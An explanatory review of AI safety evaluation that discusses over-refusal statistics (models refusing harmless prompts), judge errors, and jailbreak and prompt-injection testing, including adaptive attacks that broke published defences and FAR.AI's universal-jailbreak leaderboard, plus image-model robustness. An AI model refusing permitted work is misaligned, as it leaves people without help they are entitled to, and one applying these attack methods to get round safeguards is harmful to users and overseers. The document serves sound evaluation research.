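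A model that learns to refuse harmful requests can also learn to refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes FORTRESS, a benchmark that measures both compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal. Experts wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and serious crime, 500 of which are public. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, if the harmful prompt asks for a plan to repeat a crime, the harmless one might ask for a historical account of it.

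Each harmful prompt also has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains usable information. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the tested model's risk score is the average harm score across its responses. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses, as judged by a fourth model.

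The results for some older models show why one score is not enough:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed by far the lowest risk of the four models, but it refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of them but disclosed a lot of harmful information. But the trade-off between risk and over-refusal is not fixed, since Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both.

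The two columns use different units. An over-refusal score of 13 means that the model refused 13% of the harmless prompts. A risk score of 13 could mean that 13% of responses gave away everything on the list, or that every response gave away about an eighth of it. In the second case, the model might be nearly harmless if the missing details are the hard ones. Because the harmless prompts are all clearly harmless, the over-refusal score leaves out grey areas, such as the question about a drug dose, where models and people find the decision hardest.

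Researchers can also combine separate tests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses FORTRESS and another harmful set alongside collections of harmless requests, to distinguish a model that has become better at recognising harm from one that has only become more cautious. The harmless collections include PHTest, whose prompts contain alarming words, and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts likely to trigger a refusal. The over-refusal rate depends heavily on how tricky the harmless prompts are, so rates from different collections aren't comparable.

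Artificial Analysis combines how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones into one score, giving more weight to the first. The choice of weight can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 98%. If refusing harmful requests gets two-thirds of the weight in an average, A wins by 90.0 to 89.3. With equal weights, B wins by 91.5 to 87.5. A children's website and a chemistry laboratory would reasonably choose different weights, and both would be better off seeing the two rates separately.

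### Errors by automated judges

Testers usually can't afford to have people read every response, so they use language models as judges. In published checks, these judges tend to agree well with people. AIR-Bench's judge, for example, scored 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judges do much worse on responses to attacks, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran five kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one, on four models with downloadable weights. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counted 3 or more as harmful. Only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. (The paper attaches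 the two percentages to the wrong counts, but the rest of its figures fit this reading.)

The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on plain requests to one model and 58% of the time on those to another. Making the judges stricter or more lenient didn't help much, because the scores they gave to harmful and harmless responses overlapped almost completely.

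The study included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so its results don't show that automated judges are wrong half the time in general. The sample left out obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and it can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The models were also fairly small, and none was a leading commercial one. But a reported attack success rate counts only flagged responses as successes, so errors among them matter a great deal.

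Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Write $t$ for the true failure rate, $s$ for the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and $f$ for the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags. The rate that the tester sees is

$$\text{observed rate} = s\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.8%, and only 28% of the flagged responses are harmful. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.9%. Leading models now have failure rates in this range on many tests, so even a judge this accurate could hide most of their progress.

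A judge's false alarms inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study, called best-of-N, varies a request at random and can try it up to 10,000 times. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly be scored as a success, even if every response is safe. On one of the four models, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful, best-of-N had the lowest.

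That correction is somewhat too harsh when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if even one is harmful. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five would give a 71% chance of at least one harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Using more judges has limited benefit. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, probably because they share the same weaknesses. The paper's other remedy is to keep only the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises their average accuracy to 70% but also changes what the test measures. Judges may find it harder to spot subtle propaganda than explicit violence, so a benchmark built this way would tend to drop the subtle harms.

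Judges can also be too lenient. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warnings that they may favour longer responses or models from their own developer, and may pass a response because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. The usual advice to check the judge against experts and publish how well they agree is sensible, but the experts should see responses to the attacks used in the test. A check on ordinary responses would have missed most of the problems that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. Human labels are imperfect too, because people often disagree about harm. The labellers in that study judged whether the model was willing to comply and ignored whether its instructions would work.

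### Severity

According to Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) report a pass-fail rate as their main or only result. HarmBench, for instance, gives one attack success rate averaged over very different harms, from reproducing song lyrics to helping with a chemical weapon.

Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The others rely on their designers' judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

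The spacing between harm levels also affects the score. For their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took a clinical scale with levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 and, after consulting experts, gave the levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases at level 1 therefore count as much as one at level 3, whereas with evenly spaced weights three would be enough. Anyone who averages ratings on a five-point harm scale also chooses a spacing, usually without noticing, because averaging treats the levels as evenly spaced.

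### How often people ask

A pass-fail rate also treats common and rare requests alike. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often real users make such requests:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

They apply this to AIR-Bench results, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. For the small 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku, the numbers work out as follows:

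| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 |

The last two rows of the table above differ from the paper's summary table, which contains a mistake. The summary table lists a frequency of 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the refusal rates and prevalences beside them give about 0.0015 and 0.009. The paper's appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and using those gives the results in the table above. It looks as if somebody swapped the refusal rates and results between the two rows but not the prevalences. With either set of refusal rates, sexual content is a much more frequent problem than violence, the opposite of what the summary table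 shows.

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about 4 percentage points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ nearly tenfold. Revealing this difference is an advantage of the method, but the method assumes that users' requests resemble the benchmark's prompts and that the model refuses them equally often. Much of the sexual content people ask for may be milder than anything in AIR-Bench. A higher frequency also doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. Few people would consider explicit stories more dangerous than help with terrorism just because they are ten times as common.

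The adjustment preserves the ranking of models within a single category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Adding up the categories can change the ranking, although Yu and colleagues write that the adjustment preserves it. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% of requests across these four categories and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%, so Opus looks safer. When the failure rates are weighted by prevalence, however, they add up to about 0.020 for Opus and 0.014 for Llama, so Llama looks safer. The order reverses because Opus refused sexual content less often.

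The same approach can also give an estimate in dollars. For copyright, Yu and colleagues multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench by a 1% share of jailbreaks among real queries, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. They had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the rate for all jailbreaks.

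The award figure is also a problem because it is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, as the paper's cut-off points imply, the average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected loss. The paper presents its estimate only as an illustration of the method. A failure rate of 0.6% means little without the other numbers in the estimate, and those are very uncertain.

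The teenage mental-health benchmark combines exposure and severity into an estimate of harm, which the paper calls the burden. It multiplies the number of relevant conversations on each platform by how far the model's answers fall short of good practice, weighted by severity. For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol.

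This difference comes entirely from the number of users. The paper assumes a 59% share of teenage users for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, or about 46,200 conversations a month against 2,300, which is 20 times as many. Per conversation, the GPT model's burden was roughly a third lower. The total is more useful to a regulator deciding which company to examine first, since an improvement to ChatGPT would reach far more teenagers, while the figure per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

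The inputs are also unreliable. The Gemini row lists 14,000 conversations and a 10% share, but at the rate that fits the other two models, a 10% share would be about 7,800 conversations. The automated judge agreed with an expert on 77% of only 30 sampled items, so its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%. They disagreed mainly when the expert saw a meaning the teenager hadn't stated, which is a serious weakness in a judge of conversations about suicide.

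### Whether safety scores track general ability

Even a carefully built safety score might mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was true of many safety benchmarks at the time. A developer could then train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and present gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper called this practice "safetywashing".

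To test for it, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale in a table $B$, with a row for each model. They then found the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or $PC_1$. Each model's capability score is its position along that line:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

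This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

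Two tests of "alignment" with human preferences had high correlations with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes. The correlations with the amount of computing used in training were nearly the same. These figures are rough because they come from only 26 models. The true value for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 82%, which includes values that the researchers would call low.

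A fair objection is that these were easy targets. People vote for answers they find useful, and more capable models give more useful answers, so hardly anyone should have treated a high rank on Chatbot Arena as evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues also describe the usual defence of alignment research, which distinguishes what a system can do (capability) from how well people can direct it (alignment). On this view, a model's skills might carry over to new situations when its goals do not. Ren and colleagues reply that the standard tests didn't capture this distinction, whatever its merits. That reply is convincing for those tests, but it has little bearing on tests built to detect the difference.

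Later results suggest that refusing harmful requests is at least partly separate from general ability. Llama 3 70B scores far higher than Llama 3 8B on Ren and colleagues' own capability measure, at 4.58 to 1.10. Yet in the AIR-Bench figures that Yu and colleagues reproduce, the smaller model refused 70.9% of harmful requests and the larger one 64.6%. The FORTRESS results are mixed. Llama 3.1 405B had less than half the risk score of Llama 3.1 70B, but the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worse than the older and smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers' training priorities seem to matter more than model size.

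Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability. They recommend that designers report the correlation, which is easy to do and would help readers judge whether a new model's safety score has risen more than its general ability would predict.

An improvement in a safety score can be real even when the score correlates highly with general capability. When Cisco switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. If reasoning helps a model detect where a conversation is heading, it makes users safer, even if the developer added it to make the model better at mathematics.

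## Fixed test prompts and attackers who adapt

Even with a reliable judge and a sensible definition of harm, a test with fixed prompts can reveal a real weakness but can't establish that a model is safe. A perfect score shows only that those prompts don't work, and an attacker can try others.

GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 on HarmBench's fixed prompts, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers' safety practices. The same year, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in GPT-5's safeguards, including those against chemical and biological misuse. Both results can be true because FAR.AI's testers could look for weaknesses that HarmBench's prompts don't test for.

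### Why repeated tries are not independent

The earlier figure of 63% for 100 tries at a 1% chance each holds only if the tries are independent. The hypothetical cases below all have a success rate of about 1% when a tester tries each request once, but their success rates after 100 tries are very different.

| What lies behind the 1% | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on every try | 63% |
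| Half the requests have a 2% chance per try, the rest none | 43% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% |
| The chance is 1% for 50 tries, then 3% as the attacker learns | 87% |

The second and third cases fall below 63% because some requests are easier than others. Since $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens as $p$ rises, variation between requests always lowers the average chance of at least one success, provided that each request's chance stays the same from try to try. Rewordings of one request often exploit the same weakness, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

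Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can make a better one. But developers can learn too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by FAR.AI, points out that attackers who keep trying may draw enough attention for security staff to catch them.

These effects don't cancel out predictably, so a tester has to measure how persistence changes the attack success rate instead of calculating it from a single try. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. For more than half of the models, the two success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% to 73% in conversations, but the rates for all three Amazon models fell.

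### Published defences that failed

Researchers first learned this from image recognisers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial images. Training on a fixed set of altered images didn't help much. Models became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for new alterations as the model changed.

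Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers then forgot much of this. Many teams tested their defences on old collections of jailbreaks, or ran a standard automated attack without adjusting it to the defence. To show how much such adjustment matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences by hand.

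| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

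Most of these defences originally reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting.

This is the strongest evidence that fixed prompts can make a weak defence look excellent, but the percentages don't estimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. When they attacked the filters, their program had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often doesn't. Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attack on MELON, which succeeded 76% of the time without any such knowledge and 95% with full knowledge. The researchers also warn against comparing the defences,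 because the tests differed.

They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A fixed test may measure that limited benefit reasonably well, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence of resistance to determined attackers.

### Tries, budgets and costs

Testers mainly measure a model's resistance to persistent attackers by the attack success rate within a fixed number of tries, the attack success rate under a fixed budget, or the cost of the first successful attack.

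OpenAI's figure for 15 prompt injection attempts, discussed earlier, is a rate within a fixed number of tries. Gray Swan's public tracker uses the same measure, with results from 2.3% to 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such a rate is easy to understand, but the effort behind each try can range from ten seconds of typing to a day of automated search.

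An evaluation can avoid this problem by setting a budget for the attacker's total effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks at several budgets, using attacks that can probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. The results become noisier as the budget grows, because a high score then requires both the model and the automated grader to be robust in every scenario. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

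Testers can measure how much money or expert time the first successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request it tried on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. This measure has an advantage over a success rate for well-defended models, because it can keep rising after the rate has fallen close to zero. But if testers never succeed, they learn only that a successful attack would take at least the money or time they spent.

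None of these measures shows how much a successful attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a rating scheme that tries to combine such measures with the attacker's gain. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scheme scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new can't get a high rating, however easy it is to deploy or discover. The scheme is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

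### The FAR.AI leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI report on tests from June and July 2026, gives the clearest public comparison by cost. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

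Timm and colleagues ran all 1,500 attacks on four leading models, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They then tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of these 72 requests in at least one domain.

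| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Total | Reported cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The reported costs are for random search, which produced universal jailbreaks at a much lower rate than an expert did. For Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

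Comparing $58 with $14,200 is somewhat unfair because the two figures come from different calculations. The $58 is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $14,200 comes from a model of an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works. This cost model also counts near-duplicates as less than full successes. It gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where Grok failed, so the like-for-like gap is still very large, at least 70-fold to 140-fold depending on the domain.

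The choice of calculation changes which of Grok's domains looks weakest. Of the four domains, cybersecurity is the cheapest to break by average spending ($24) but the most expensive by the cost of a first success ($206). The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

The $14,200 figure mostly reflects how far FAR.AI searched. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and also for Grok and Gemini in biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The leaderboard therefore can't show which of the two strongest models is better defended. The figure is also a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. Zero successes in 1,000 attacks are consistent with a universal jailbreak rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need 333 tries on average but would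 have a 9% chance of finding one in the first 33.

Timm and colleagues also compared the automated judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judges wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually miss the 75% threshold. This might partly explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology, though the expert's attacks included ten for the older Grok 4.3, so the threshold could be reached.

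Judge errors probably don't explain the good results for Claude and GPT models. The human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in random samples of 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Why zero universal jailbreaks is not proof of security

FAR.AI's test is much broader than a typical list of prompts, but it isn't adaptive. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that repeatedly queries a model and revises the attack in response, because running such searches across so many combinations and requests was too expensive. They also fixed the follow-up messages in advance. A result of zero therefore shows only that a model passed a very large fixed test.

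Other testers have broken some of the same models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken it in six hours. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

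*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, also says that people have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Claude Fable 5's result also depends on when it was tested. The US order that shut the model down in June was a response to a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing the jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models since then, so the July ranking is already out of date as a guide to choosing a model.

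Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. FAR.AI seems to understand the limits of its fixed test well, and it sensibly draws a strong conclusion only when a model fails. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop, but one that meets the standard may still be insecure.

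Fixed tests can also identify badly defended models fairly well. In the Future of Life Institute's table, the HarmBench scores were 0.98 for OpenAI's model, 0.92 for Anthropic's, 0.65 for Google's and 0.40 for xAI's (now SpaceXAI's). Eight months later, FAR.AI's results for newer models and harder attacks put the companies in a compatible order. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the older scores were a good guide to which ones had weak safeguards.

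General ability explains little of why some models resist jailbreaks better than others, as with refusal rates. Scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute.

### Whether adaptive tests are practical

Adaptive tests can take a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, an automated jailbreak method, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short piece of text. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. University groups are unlikely to match that for every new model.

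But the expense falls mainly on tests of models that resist attack, because a tester can stop as soon as a cheap attack succeeds. FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok with only a few thousand dollars of random search. Testers could reasonably start with cheap fixed attacks and save adaptive ones for the models that pass.

Repeatability is a harder problem. If an attacker adjusts to each model, different models face different prompts, and repeated runs on the same model may give different results. Testers can reduce this problem by standardizing the attacker instead of the prompts. They would run the same attacking program several times on each model, with the same budget each time, and report how much the results vary.

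OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in one of the company's sets of known prompt injections, on which GPT-5.1 had scored 0.649. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to discover new attacks by playing against other models. OpenAI can run the same attacker on successive models, but customers could compare other companies' models only if those were tested against it too. Any standard attacker will also become outdated, and developers may train their models to resist it in particular. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target.

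The result also depends on the attacker's skill. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since it sets one program against the best efforts of hundreds of people, but a pass against the program alone would still have been misleading.

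In FAR.AI's test, one person chose all 500 expert attacks, and someone else might have found more or fewer jailbreaks. Skill seems to have had less effect on where the weaknesses appeared. Across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, expert and random attacks had very similar patterns of success (rank correlation 0.93). But both sets used the same underlying techniques, so an expert using different techniques might have found other weaknesses.

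The skill objection is most serious when a model passes, because the attacker may just have been unskilled. A successful jailbreak exposes a weakness in the model regardless of the attacker's skill. Results on other models can help show whether the attacks were too weak, just as they can help show whether a test is too easy. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence of robustness because the same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of them for Grok and Gemini.

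## Testing models that read or generate images

A chatbot benchmark consists of written requests and a judge that evaluates the written answers. Hardly any of this works for an image recogniser, which takes no requests and can't refuse anything. A vision-language model answers in text, but the danger may be in a photograph, and a text benchmark contains no photographs. A tester could reuse the written requests for an image generator but would have to judge pictures instead of text.

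Images also give attackers more options than text. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that an attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously, whereas text comes in separate units, which makes it hard to search for a small change that works. Developers often build these models by connecting an existing image-reading component to a language model and then training everything except that component. Safety training may therefore leave the image-reading component unchanged, and the extra training can also weaken the language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A good score on a text benchmark is only weak evidence that a model is free of either problem.

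### Small changes to a photograph

Image recognisers come closest to having an agreed test. The tester takes a photograph and looks for a slightly altered version that the model mislabels. Under the most common rule, the tester may change every pixel but may not change any colour value by more than a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. For small photographs the limit is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

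Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for a photograph, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the alteration. Robust accuracy over $N$ photographs is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Taking the minimum gives the model no credit for a photograph if even one permitted alteration makes it choose the wrong label.

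Testers can't try every possible alteration to a photograph, so they run attacks and count how many photographs the model still classifies correctly. The resulting score is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more of them. This made published figures unreliable for years, since a defence could look strong if researchers had tested it only with a weak attack.

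*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by running the same strong attack on every model it evaluated and publishing a leaderboard. The attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods. Three use the model's internals to find changes to an image that push the model towards a mistake, and the fourth only sends queries. Each method runs only on the images for which the previous ones failed to cause a mistake, and no settings need tuning.

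Earlier attempts lacked some of these features. The RobustML project collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to test them, but too few volunteers did. Two competitions had fixed deadlines, so they missed every defence that came later.

RobustBench also excludes models that behave randomly, models that give an attacker no useful gradient (the signal showing which way to change each pixel), and models that run an optimisation procedure for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often block standard attacks without making a model much more robust. They accepted the risk of biasing the leaderboard because they thought reliable results mattered more than including every defence.

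RobustBench does not rely on AutoAttack alone. The software flags AutoAttack results that look unreliable, and outsiders can submit adaptive attacks, whose results appear in a separate column. For the top model in early 2021, robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack, a difference of two photographs in a test set of 10,000.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took stock of the leaderboard's 186 robust models and compared their accuracy on unaltered photographs with that of ordinary models of the same or similar design:

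| Test set and limit | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 0.5 on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

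The last column is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related design rather than the same one. Still, it shows a drawback that most robustness papers leave out.

The best model on the main CIFAR-10 list labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is only 75.28%. Alterations that people can barely see therefore still lower its accuracy by about 18 percentage points on very simple photographs. The CIFAR-10 test is far from saturated, but it has no entries newer than 2024, most likely because researchers moved on to language models.

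The protocol has critics. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, recounts that a later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Talluri also describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the best option each time. Croce and colleagues had already conceded that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient. A high rank on RobustBench is therefore good evidence that a model resists small changes to a picture, but weak evidence that it resists other threats, such as rotation or recolouring.

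*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different objection, that the 8/255 limit is unrealistically generous because simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered pictures. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the detectors were tested against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them, and attacks designed to do so have beaten such detectors before.

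### Why agreement was easier for image recognisers

A computer can score an image classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels, so nobody has to decide what counts as harm. The labels also prevent a useless model from scoring well. A classifier that calls everything a cat gets only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, whereas a chatbot that refuses every request gets the best possible attack success rate, zero.

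The limit on the attacker also removes the need to check altered pictures one by one, because researchers chose it so that the true label should stay the same after any permitted change. Text has no equivalent limit, since adding the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Developers also submitted models that anyone could download, so the organisers could run a strong white-box attack on all of them.

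*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that attack and defence research on language models isn't making progress, makes a similar comparison, describing the newer problems as less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. It also points out that progress was slow even on small perturbations, so a shared test doesn't guarantee better defences, though it does make the lack of progress visible.

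Some of this advantage disappears when the model answers in sentences. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) applies perturbation tests in 12 languages to models that describe pictures. A picture can have many good captions, so the test has no single correct label. The researchers also alter images to make insulting output more likely, then pair them with toxic text prompts. The attacker is still bounded in these tests, but somebody again has to judge the answers.

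### Harmless words with a harmless picture

A text-only benchmark can't include requests that are dangerous only in combination with an image. For example, a user might photograph a bottle of bleach beside a bottle of ammonia and ask for a cleaning mixture that uses everything in the picture. The photograph and the question are each innocent on their own, but an answer that complies could poison the user.

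*MSTS* (2025) introduces a test of 400 such combinations across 40 hazard categories. It found clear problems in several open models, which were safer when tested on the same hazards with text alone. Translating the prompts into ten other languages raised the rate of unsafe answers. With only ten prompts per category, the test is better at showing that a problem exists than at showing which hazards a model handles worst.

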